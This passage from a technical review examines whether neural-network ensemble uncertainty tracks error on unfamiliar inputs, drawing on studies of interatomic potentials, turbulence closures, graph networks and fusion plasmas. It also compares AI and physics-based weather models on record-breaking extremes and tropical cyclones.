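- **Bootstrap:** each network trains on a random resample of the data, in which some arrangements appear several times and others not at all.
- **Random initialisation:** each network trains on the same data from different starting weights.
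- **Dropout:** one trained network makes 100 predictions, each with a different random 10 percent of its units switched off.
- **Snapshots:** one network trains for a long time, and the researchers save a copy of it every 100 passes through the data.

The reported uncertainty is the standard deviation of the 100 predictions, without any later correction.

The four ensembles were about equally accurate on a held-out tenth of the data. Typical energy errors ranged from 6.2 to 9.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which is within the expected accuracy of DFT. This was probably an easy test, because the held-out arrangements came from the same simulations as the training data, and many must have been nearly identical to arrangements in the training set.

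The bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty tracked its errors across atomic arrangements most closely, but it was often too small, particularly for the forces on atoms. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the underestimates to near-copies in the data. A resample that leaves out one moment of a simulation usually still contains a very similar one, so the ensemble's members learn from almost the same data. The dropout ensemble's average uncertainty matched or exceeded its average error.

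On familiar data, average ensemble spread and average error were of similar size, but the correlation between spread and error across arrangements was generally weak, except in the bootstrap ensemble. These results support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that ensemble spread is a reliable guide to accuracy on such data.

### Stretching and compressing the crystals

To test the ensembles on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers calculated how the energy of a perfect crystal at absolute zero changes with the spacing of its atoms. They varied the spacing by 10 percent in each direction, more than three times the largest deliberate strain in the training data. They stretched diamond in all three dimensions, so a 10 percent increase in spacing raised its volume by a third.

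For graphene and graphite, the predictions were accurate near the normal spacing, and the DFT values lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble average. Under strong compression or stretching, the predictions diverged from the DFT values, and the uncertainty often grew more slowly than the error.

The ensembles did much worse on diamond. Most DFT values lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, and the predicted energy flattened out as the crystal stretched, although the true energy rises. The training data included hundreds of diamond arrangements, but the atomic surroundings along the diamond curve barely overlapped with those in the data. The predicted vibration frequencies of diamond, which depend on the curvature of the energy, were also badly wrong. The uncertainty ranges for these frequencies were often wide, but the true values still frequently lay outside them.

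Farther from the training data, the uncertainty rose modestly as the networks began to extrapolate, more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. Kurniawan and colleagues saw this with all four kinds of ensemble and all three crystals, although for graphene and graphite they had to change the spacing by 20 percent before it appeared. A user could therefore get the same reported uncertainty for a mildly strained crystal and an extremely strained one.

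*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites this result and another study in which ensemble uncertainty was overconfident and predicted actual error poorly.

### More dropout and a different network

To test whether more dropout would correct overconfidence, the researchers raised the share of units switched off from 10 percent to as much as 80 percent, which makes the members of a dropout ensemble differ more. For stretched diamond, the uncertainty grew and the predicted energy began to rise as it should, though the researchers regard that rise as incidental. For compressed diamond, neither the error nor the uncertainty changed much. At 80 percent, the network could no longer learn the task and predicted nearly the same energy at every spacing. For the vibration frequencies, more dropout increased both the uncertainty and the errors, and the predictions remained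 overconfident.

The study then repeated the test with SchNet, a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring atoms, trained on the same data to similar accuracy. The SchNet ensemble was also overconfident outside the training range, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off. The problem is therefore unlikely to come from one particular design, but two designs trained on one dataset are too few to establish a general rule.

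### Do saturated units explain the fall?

One possible cause is the bounded tanh activation. If an extreme input pushes most units to their limits (saturation), the output hardly responds to further changes in the input, and the ensemble members' predictions may stop diverging.

Kurniawan and colleagues checked the last hidden layer of the bootstrap ensemble at three spacings of graphene:

| Spacing | Reported uncertainty | Units in the last hidden layer |
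|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Å, extreme compression | Reduced | Saturated |
| 2.3 Å, moderate compression | Relatively high | Spread out |
| Near the normal spacing | Low | Also saturated |

The units saturated on familiar inputs as well as extreme ones, so the researchers conclude that saturation cannot fully explain the fall in uncertainty. However, uncertainty was low at the two spacings where the units were saturated and relatively high at the one where they were not. Near the normal spacing, training makes the members agree whether or not their units saturate, so agreement there is little evidence of what causes agreement far away.

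There are two other reasons to doubt that saturation is the full explanation. Tanh networks level off, which explains why disagreement might stop growing far from the data, but not why it would fall. SchNet's uncertainty also stopped growing in some cases, even though its standard activation, a smoothed version of ReLU, does not level off for large positive inputs. Training the same ensembles with another activation would test the explanation directly, which Kurniawan and colleagues recommend but did not do.

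They also suggest that the members may lack the information needed to differ in extreme regions. They did not test this explanation, which comes close to restating the result.

### Withholding half of a turbulence formula

An experiment on turbulence gave a more favourable result. Simulations of flowing air or water cannot follow every small eddy, so engineers add a turbulence closure, a model of how the missing eddies affect the larger flow. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a closure with a known formula. The formula has two inputs, which measure how strongly the flow stretches and rotates, and three outputs, which all lie between −1 and 1. Its form changes with the sign of D, a quantity that depends on the inputs.

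The networks learned from 80,000 noiseless examples. The researchers compared an ensemble of 40 small ReLU networks with dropout, with stochastic variational inference (which fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights of one network), and with exact and approximate Gaussian processes. They trained each method on the full range of inputs, then only where D was positive or zero, and then only where D was negative or zero. The test grid of 490,000 points always covered the full range, so these typical errors average over familiar and withheld inputs:

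| Method | Trained on all inputs | Trained on D ≥ 0 | Trained on D ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 0.0005 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Dropout | 0.0008 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Variational inference | 0.0009 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.0017 | 0.021 | 0.059 |

Withholding one side made the ensemble's error 82 to 90 times as large and the exact Gaussian process's error about 800 to 1,300 times as large. None of the methods learned to predict the withheld side.

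With training on D ≥ 0, every method's reported uncertainty rose in the withheld region and broadly followed the error. With training on D ≤ 0, the largest error was not at the point farthest from the training data. For every method except the ensemble, uncertainty increased with distance and missed this pattern. The ensemble followed it better, which Grogan and colleagues count as an advantage of basing uncertainty on disagreement among its members. The ensemble also had the best likelihood score in both tests.

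The ensemble was still overconfident over much of the withheld region in the D ≥ 0 test and at the border of the training data in the other test. The paper describes its figures for average spread as standard deviations, but for several methods they are compatible with its likelihood scores only if they are variances. If they are variances, the ensemble's typical spread was about 0.015 in one test and 0.022 in the other, which makes its typical error roughly twice its spread.

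Dropout greatly underestimated its error, which by the same reading was typically about 13 times its spread in one test and nearly 50 times in the other. The likely reason is that the stated dropout rate was only 0.1 percent. The network has about 60 hidden units, so at that rate around 94 percent of its predictions would be made with no units switched off and would be identical. The carbon study used a rate a hundred times as high, so this result is weak evidence about dropout in general.

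The Gaussian processes, by contrast, were probably too uncertain in places where their predictions were good. The study shows that an ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs and partly indicate where its errors are largest. But the problem was unusually clean, with two inputs, no noise and unlimited data from a formula.

### Graph networks that agree too closely

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that graph networks in an ensemble often disagree too little for their disagreement to be a useful measure of epistemic uncertainty. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a road network or a molecule. In the networks they studied, each node repeatedly combines its own information with its neighbours'. They tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets, four of them regression tasks.

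On a road network, the task was to estimate traffic speed at places without measurements. The researchers compared the ensemble with a trivial forecast that gives every place the average speed and the overall spread of speeds:

| Method | Typical error | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial forecast | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
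| Gaussian process on the graph | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the trivial forecast, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that the typical likelihood it gave the true speeds was only about a third of the trivial forecast's. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at places with measurements, where it should have been lowest. The Gaussian process became more uncertain away from the measurements. One graph network, which had a distribution over its weights, scored 1.32, slightly better than the trivial forecast.

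On the other regression tasks, ensembles usually assigned the true values about 5 percent higher likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20 percent in a reference result from computer vision. Vieira and colleagues then kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its uncertainty with that of one randomly chosen member. The score was almost unchanged, so nearly all the improvement came from better predictions.

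They also compared the epistemic variance, which is the disagreement between members, with the aleatoric variance that the members themselves predict. The ratio was often well below 1. For comparison, they cite a ratio of about 5 from a computer vision study. An identity makes it possible to estimate the disagreement from the published errors. If M members predict μ₁ to μ_M, their average is μ and the true value is y, then

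(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. The accuracy gained by averaging is therefore the same quantity as the disagreement:

| Dataset | Typical error, one network | Typical error, ensemble | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 1.113 | 1.086 | 0.24 |
| Chameleon | 1.215 | 1.132 | 0.44 |
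| QM9, a 5 percent sample | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.13 |

The ensemble's typical error is 2.6 to 4.5 times the disagreement among its members. On Artnetviews, where the intervals were well calibrated overall, the implied epistemic-to-aleatoric ratio is only about 0.05.

A low ratio can be appropriate when outcomes are very noisy and data are plentiful, because most of the uncertainty should then be aleatoric. A ratio from a vision task is also not a natural standard for other data. The road network is stronger evidence because the total uncertainty there was clearly wrong.

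### Results for densely connected nodes

The researchers also tested a shift on Artnetviews by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on those whose neighbours are most closely linked. The share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. If the targets vary equally in both test sets, the typical error rose by about 26 percent. The ensemble's likelihood advantage over one network was below 3 percent, smaller than on familiar nodes. On a classification task with the same kind of shift, the advantage was below 1 percent.

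These results show that the ensemble gained no special advantage on unfamiliar nodes. Vieira and colleagues report only accuracy and likelihood for this test, so we can't tell whether the ensemble's members disagreed more on those nodes.

To explain the close agreement, they prove a limit on how much the members can differ. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences across all edges. It is low when neighbouring nodes have similar predictions, which is what repeated averaging over neighbours encourages. If all members agree at the nodes with training labels, their total variance is at most

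(ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy compatible with their predictions at the labelled nodes, and λ measures how strongly the edges connect the unlabelled nodes to the labelled ones. For a single unlabelled node with k labelled neighbours, λ equals k. If ρ − E_min is 1, the variance at that node is at most 1 when it has one labelled neighbour and at most 0.25 when it has four.

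The theorem is consistent with the weaker collapse on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often differ, but it does not establish the cause. It assumes a limit on energy, and a looser limit allows more disagreement without requiring it. The theorem also applies only when every connected part of the graph has at least one labelled node. A new molecule has no labelled nodes, so the theorem cannot explain the agreement on QM9.

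A separate test shows that the members' similar predictions came from different weights. In the regression tasks, a network with the average of all the members' weights predicted about as badly as the trivial forecast.

### Evidence from other regression tasks

Reported uncertainty can still rank predictions by their likely error when the intervals are too narrow. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict how fast the plasma in a fusion reactor starts to drift towards the wall. The data combined real plasmas from the Alcator C-Mod reactor with simulated plasmas for another reactor, SPARC. The networks disagreed more on cases farther from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases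 with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. The 90 percent intervals contained 89.2 percent of the true values for C-Mod, but only 81.4 percent for the most elongated or highest-pressure SPARC plasmas.

Ranking atoms by disagreement also identified the worst error in a study of ice and water. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble of MACE networks, another kind of graph network, on ice with up to 288 atoms and tested them on ice and liquid water with up to 1,728. In both materials, the atom on which the networks disagreed most was also the worst predicted and had the least familiar surroundings, and its error grew with the size of the system. Some of that growth is expected, because the largest error among 1,728 atoms will usually exceed the largest among 288. The result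 does not show that the amount of disagreement matches the size of the error.

Disagreement among networks was a worse guide to their error on simple formulas. *Exactness at Inference* trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at 2.2 to 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, but the networks' typical error was above 4, and their disagreement was less than a quarter of the error. For 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, the disagreement at new distances was only 9 percent of the error.

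*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) reports a similar failure on the function x³, with 40 noisy training points between −4 and 4. A Bayesian mixture of networks gave good uncertainty estimates inside this range, but its bounds failed to enclose the data outside it. The test is demanding because x³ quickly departs from a straight line beyond the training range. The tangent at x = 4 reaches 256 at x = 8, where the true value is 512, an error of about 85 times the standard deviation of the noise.

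Uncertainty can also be too small when the prediction is good. A network in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) predicted the stress in a material at strains beyond those in its training data. It followed the true response well at moderately higher strains, but at very large strains it reported a narrower spread than the data showed. The model mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so more disagreement between ensemble members would not directly correct the problem.

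| Task | Withheld or unusual inputs | Method | Change in error | Change in reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon energy | Spacing changed by 10 to 20 percent | Four ensembles of 100 tanh networks | Keeps growing | Rises slowly, then levels off or falls |
| Carbon energy | The same | SchNet ensemble | Grows | Too small, and levels off in some cases |
| Turbulence closure | One side of the formula | 40 ReLU networks | 82 to 90 times as large over the full grid | Rises and partly tracks the error, but is too small |
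| Artnetviews | Nodes with closely linked neighbours | Five graph networks | Explained variance falls from 0.60 to 0.36 | Spread not reported; likelihood gain below 3 percent |
| Fusion plasma | Most elongated or highest-pressure plasmas (not withheld) | Five transformers | Higher where disagreement is higher | Rises, but coverage of 90 percent intervals falls to 81.4 percent |
| Ice and water | Larger systems, and all liquid water | MACE ensemble | Grows with system size at the most uncertain atom | Grows with system size |
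| sin(x² + y²) | Larger distances from the origin | Six networks | Reaches more than 4 | Less than a quarter of the error |

### What could explain the differences

Kurniawan and colleagues built ensembles in four ways and found the same pattern each time, so the choice of method does not explain the carbon result. Passing information along a graph does not explain the difference between the SchNet and MACE results either, since both models do it. But the two results may not conflict, because the SchNet test measured how the spread changed as a crystal deformed, while the MACE test identified which atom had the most disagreement.

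Distance from the training data may matter more. The carbon ensembles' uncertainty also rose at first, and the turbulence tests may have stayed within the range where it rises. The activation function may instead explain the difference, because the turbulence ensemble used ReLU networks, whose disagreement should in theory keep growing with distance. Both explanations are conjectures, since neither study varied the activation function or tested the turbulence networks farther from the training data.

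The shape of the true function is another possible explanation. The turbulence outputs stay between −1 and 1, which limits the error of any prediction that also stays in that range, whereas the energy of a crystal rises steeply under compression. If a function bends sharply outside the training range, all the ensemble members can be wrong in the same way. *Exactness at Inference* offers a similar explanation for its low ratios, that ReLU networks all continue in the same direction. The ratios fit this explanation, but the paper does not isolate the cause. Uncertainty estimates also depend on the method. In the toy problem of Haußmann and colleagues, the four methods gave visibly different uncertainty outside the training range because each makes different assumptions about the unknown function.

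Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from what they measured. In the fusion and turbulence studies, reported uncertainty was too small but tended to be higher where errors were larger, so an engineer could use it to decide which cases to check with a slower, more accurate calculation. In the carbon study, higher uncertainty no longer corresponded to larger error at extreme spacings.

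Recalibration cannot fix an uncertainty estimate that fails to separate inputs with small errors from inputs with large ones. Suppose an ensemble's spread is 0.2 both for a mildly compressed crystal, where the error is 0.3, and for an extremely compressed one, where it is 3. Any rule that converts spread into an interval must give both crystals intervals of the same width. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which models chose their own new training examples. Calibration could not correct a poor uncertainty estimate, and in some cases the models improved less with calibrated uncertainty than without it.

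## Records from weather forecasting

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence on how neural networks handle extremes in practice. Several networks and a leading physics-based system have forecast the same days for the whole globe, and forecasters can soon check the results. Evaluations published in 2026 still differ on which kind of model forecasts extremes better, mainly because they penalise errors differently.

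### Local records that fell in 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three neural networks, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on local weather records set in 2020. They compared the networks with HRES, a high-resolution model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves physical equations for the atmosphere.

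Their map has 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica, each a quarter of a degree wide. For cell s and calendar month m, the heat record is

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m from 1979 to 2017

Here x is the ERA5 temperature two metres above the ground, which Zhang and colleagues sampled four times a day. The July record in a cell is therefore the highest of about 4,800 readings. A reading from midnight or noon Universal Time in July 2020 counts as record-breaking if it exceeds that record. Cold records use the lowest temperature, and wind records use the highest wind speed ten metres above the ground.

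By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the year's readings was a heat record. The thresholds stay fixed after 2017, so a single heat wave can count many times in one cell and again in each neighbouring cell, and there were far fewer separate weather events than records. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell, the ranking of the models did not change.

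A monthly record is an extreme target value for its place and season, but it may still fall within the range of the network's training data. A record-warm January day may be no warmer than an ordinary day in April. A global network also learns from other regions, which probably helped GraphCast forecast Dubai's rainfall.

Across all readings in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller typical temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made). All three networks did better than HRES on wind at nearly all lead times. On record-breaking readings, however, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days. The two networks with forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern that year.

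Zhang and colleagues judged the networks against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is common practice, but it meant that the models were tested on slightly different records. The researchers therefore repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for daily use, judging all the models against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES again did better.

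That version of GraphCast was further trained on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Its larger errors on the 2020 records therefore cannot come only from a lack of such records in its training data.

### Errors that grow with the margin of the record

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the records by margin, the amount by which a reading exceeded the old record. In two-day forecasts, the networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin. Most of the error was bias, with predictions too low for heat and wind records and too high for cold records. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records as the margin grew. Its predictions for heat and wind records tended to be slightly too low, but by much less than the networks' predictions.

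The researchers compare this behaviour to a soft cap, as if each forecast had an approximate local limit near the most extreme value in the training data. With a hard cap at the old record, a forecast would be 1 degree too low when the temperature exceeded the old record by 1 degree, and 5 degrees too low when it exceeded it by 5. With a soft cap, forecasts still rise in more extreme weather, but by too little.

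Shrinkage towards the conditional mean also produces a straight line, so the line alone does not prove that there is a cap. In the earlier Gaussian example, where R² was 0.64, the ideal forecast had no cap but still fell short by an average of 0.36 times the outcome.

The networks also tended to forecast records at the same places and times as each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the same biases from their common training data. If so, comparing their forecasts would often give no warning of a missed record.

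### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only when an extreme event occurs favours models that predict extremes often, whether or not they get the timing right. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. For example, if an agency judged its forecasters only on days when a flood occurred, a forecaster who predicted a flood every day would never miss one, and the false alarms would not count.

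The Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. Take the ideal forecast and multiply it by 1.25, so that the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do. The stretched forecast contains exactly the same information as the original:

| Forecast | Typical error over all cases | Typical error when the outcome is 4 | How often the forecast reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal average | 0.60 | 1.52 | Once in 3.5 million cases |
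| The same, multiplied by 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Once in 32,000 cases |

Outcomes of 4 or more also occur once in 32,000 cases. The stretched forecast is slightly worse overall but much better on the observed extremes, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues found for HRES. But about 84 percent of the stretched forecast's predictions of 4 or more are false alarms, and a score based only on observed extremes leaves out most of these false alarms.

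A physics-based forecast such as HRES resembles the stretched forecast in this respect. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, with extremes about as frequent as in reality. Training a network with squared error instead pushes its forecasts towards the average of all possible courses.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a check that selects cases by forecast instead of outcome. They kept only the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES again had the smaller error. This is useful evidence because the stretched forecast in the table would have the larger error in such a test. When both forecasts in the table exceed 4, the average outcome equals the lower forecast. However, the check covers far fewer cases than the main comparison and leaves out every case in which only HRES falsely predicted a record.

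They also compared the models at different warning levels by adding the same multiple of the forecasts' standard deviation to every forecast. Adding more catches more records but raises more false alarms. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's record forecasts came true. The results for the other two networks were similar. A tendency to forecast too low would not by itself produce this result, since the two forecasts in the table would tie on this test. However, the main version of the test used different reference data for HRES and the networks.

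Stretching alone also does not easily explain why HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, because stretching gains little when the weather is highly predictable. In the Gaussian example, if the forecasts explain 96 percent of the variance, as they might one day ahead, stretching reduces the typical error at an outcome of 4 only from 0.25 to 0.22. HRES probably also had a real advantage at short lead times.

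### Forecasts that are too low but still informative

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring how much information the forecasts contain. A forecast can be far too low and still identify the dangerous days. Suppose the record at some place is 35°C, and two models forecast five days (the numbers are invented):

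| Day | Actual temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| Tuesday | 31 | 30 | 37 |
| Wednesday | 34 | 32 | 33 |
| Thursday | 37, a record | 33 | 36 |
| Friday | 39, a record | 34 | 38 |

Model A never forecasts a record, and its typical error on the two record days is 4.5 degrees, compared with 1 degree for Model B. But Model A's two highest forecasts fall on those days, so a forecaster who knew the model's bias could issue a warning whenever the model forecast 33 degrees or more and would be right every time. Model B forecasts a higher temperature for Tuesday than for Thursday, so any warning level low enough to trigger a warning for Thursday's record also produces a false alarm on Tuesday.

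Biegert and colleagues used data from 2020 to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities:

1. For one location, variable and lead time, they collected 702 pairs of forecasts and outcomes.
2. They gave each forecast value a distribution of outcomes. A higher forecast could never imply a lower chance of exceeding any given level. Among all the distributions that obey this rule, the method, called isotonic distributional regression, finds those that fit the 702 outcomes best.
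3. They scored the distributions only above a threshold t, such as the old record.

The score for one case is

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, for z from t upwards

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a model rules out a record and the record falls by 2 degrees, the score is 2. If the temperature stays below the record, any probability placed above it raises the score, so false alarms count too.

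In the five-day example, this recalibration would give Model A a 100 percent chance of a record on each of Thursday and Friday. Model B would get 50 percent for Tuesday, 50 percent for Thursday and 100 percent for Friday. Model A would score much better, although its original forecasts were much too low on both record days.

With real forecasts, GraphCast beat HRES in the main test for every variable (temperature, wind, air pressure and daily precipitation), every type of monthly record and every lead time. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking changed little between moderate thresholds and records.

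The differences were small at most individual locations. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi scored best in 28 percent of the combinations of location, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26 percent and HRES in 19 percent. In about 97 percent of the combinations, no model was significantly better than all the others, which is a demanding standard because a model has to beat each rival separately. That 97 percent includes the 3.4 percent of combinations in which every available network significantly beat HRES.

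### Fitting to the evaluation data

The method fits the probabilities to the same outcomes it then uses to score them. In the five-day example, Model A gets a perfect score just for putting five days in the right order, which doesn't show that its bias will be the same next week. The real fits used 702 cases, but very few were records. About a third of the locations had at least one monthly heat record in 2020, and those locations averaged about three record readings each, possibly from a single heat wave.

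Fitting to earlier years would be more realistic, but the method then fails completely for records. Its distributions contain only outcomes from the fitting data. If those data belong to the archive that defines the records, a new record gets a probability of zero, and every model gets the same score, the margin by which the record was broken. Biegert and colleagues demonstrated this with HRES and Pangu-Weather, fitting the method to data from 2018 and 2019.

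At the 99th percentile, where the method still works, those fits mostly preserved the ranking of the two models. But the scores were worse than with fits to the evaluation data, and about six times as high for air pressure one day ahead. The main results therefore show how informative the forecasts could have been after ideal recalibration, not how well anyone could have warned of the 2020 records at the time.

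The reference data also favoured the networks, which had trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. Biegert and colleagues repeated the comparison using ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and the operational GraphCast still generally beat HRES. But its extra training had included 2020, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Both comparisons also used a grid six times as coarse as the one Zhang and colleagues used, which may have removed fine detail that HRES forecasts well.

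### Counting misses and false alarms

A later study resolves much of the disagreement. For Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, the lead researchers of the two conflicting studies worked together. They compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a network from Microsoft, on the local records of 2022. None of the networks had trained on that year, and all the models started from the same analysis and faced the same reference data. The results below combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

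| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora forecast 0.38 times as many. For every 1,000 actual heat records, HRES caught 531 and raised 990 false alarms, while Aurora caught 268 and raised 112 false alarms. Using HRES instead of Aurora therefore meant about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra record caught. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might accept the extra false alarms, but a power company that has to shut down equipment might not.

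The ranking depended on the score. When only observed records counted, HRES generally did best at all lead times, as in the original study. On a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms as well as misses, at longer lead times HRES did worst and Aurora generally did best.

The second score is not neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the record is 30 degrees, a forecast of 29 and an outcome of 31 give a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 31 and an outcome of 29 give a penalty of 3. False alarms made up 86 percent of HRES's total penalty for heat records, so its poor result depends heavily on this weighting. Like ordinary squared error, the score also favours models that forecast the average outcome.

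The researchers then split the threshold-weighted error into two parts. The first measures how well the forecasts distinguish between cases, and the second measures how far their values are from the best recalibrated ones. All four models distinguished cases about equally well, though Pangu-Weather did somewhat worse. Most of the difference in scores came from the second part, which recalibration can in principle reduce.

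After the recalibration used in the June study, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer led consistently at longer ones. This agrees with the evidence that its advantage in the original study was largest at short lead times. GraphCast came first in every comparison in the June study, but not on data that no network had seen. The new test also used a finer grid and a different year, so the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

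The study covers only one year, and ECMWF's analysis slightly favours HRES because both come from the same forecasting system. The study also fits its recalibration to the evaluation data, a weakness it shares with the earlier study.

### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

All the networks in these comparisons give a single forecast. Newer networks produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, and training does not push each forecast towards the average. But Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data.

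In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these networks with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 178 tropical cyclones whose sustained winds reached at least 64 knots, the threshold for a hurricane. They tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. They tested FGN and an operational version of GenCast, both with extra training on ECMWF analyses, on 53 storms from 2025. Each forecast ran for 15 days, with 49 or 50 members per model.

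The location score used a probability map, made by marking where each ensemble member placed the storm and smoothing those points. A model scored well if its map had a high probability density at the storm's actual position. This is better than measuring the error of the average position, because an ensemble may split between two likely paths, and the average then lies between them, where no member puts the storm.

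In 2025, FGN scored better than IFS-ENS on about 90 percent of the 41 qualifying storms, and GenCast on 78 percent. The average scores imply that FGN gave a storm's actual position about 2.5 times the probability density that IFS-ENS did. The advantage over IFS-ENS was smaller in the earlier period, when GenCast scored better on 68 percent of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58 percent.

A storm qualified only if at least ten members of every model produced it at five or more of the same forecast times. The score therefore leaves out storms that some model largely failed to predict. On average, 79 percent of FGN's members produced the observed storm, compared with 66 percent for IFS-ENS. But every storm in the test occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too, and the test can't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

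Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a physics-based ensemble from the United States predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. The two benchmarks used different models, seasons and scores, so their results are not directly comparable.

Both networks tested in 2025 underestimated peak winds by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times, although FGN located the storms better. IFS-ENS's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 percent. The earlier experiment that withheld strong storms from FourCastNet's training had a similar result, with accurate forecasts of storm paths but not of intensity. But most of the 2025 storms were probably not unprecedented, so a lack of strong storms in training is a less likely explanation for these errors.

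Smoothing is also an unlikely cause. FGN's wind fields contained more fine detail than ECMWF's analysis, and GenCast's contained nearly as much. Chalumeau and colleagues point instead to the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the winds and pressures in both networks' forecasts stayed close to ERA5's despite extra training on ECMWF data with stronger cyclones. This resemblance doesn't prove the cause, but it is consistent with the networks having learned from records in which the strongest winds were too weak. More storms from the same source would not correct that bias.

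FGN and GenCast learned that stronger winds come with lower pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. A forecast can therefore have a realistic relation between wind and pressure even when its winds are too weak and its pressure is too high.

These ensembles also show whether reported uncertainty matches error near cyclones. In a calibrated ensemble of 49 members, the actual wind is equally likely to take any of 50 ranks among the members' forecasts, so it should fall outside their range in 4 percent of cases. At intermediate lead times, it fell outside the range of FGN and GenCast more often than that, so their members' forecasts were too similar. The actual wind was above this range more often than below it, as one would expect if the forecasts were too weak. IFS-ENS forecasts were too spread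 out at short and intermediate lead times. At long lead times all three ensembles looked well calibrated, but by then most of the storms had died out.

FGN thus predicted storm positions best, but its ensemble tended to be overconfident about the wind around them. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that results depend on the type of extreme and even on the particular event. They cited the 2021 North American winter storm, which networks forecast well, and that year's Pacific Northwest heat wave, which networks forecast worse than HRES did.

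### Do training choices matter more than architecture?

If networks differ in how badly they underpredict extremes, the differences might show what to change. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI weather models and argue that the loss, the data and the training schedule matter more than the architecture. For extremes, they propose that

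bias ≈ −α·δ

where δ is the amount by which an event exceeds the most extreme training example. The slope α should depend on the loss and the training data but not on the architecture, provided the network is large enough. An α of 0.3 means that a forecast falls short by another 0.3 units for each further unit of exceedance.

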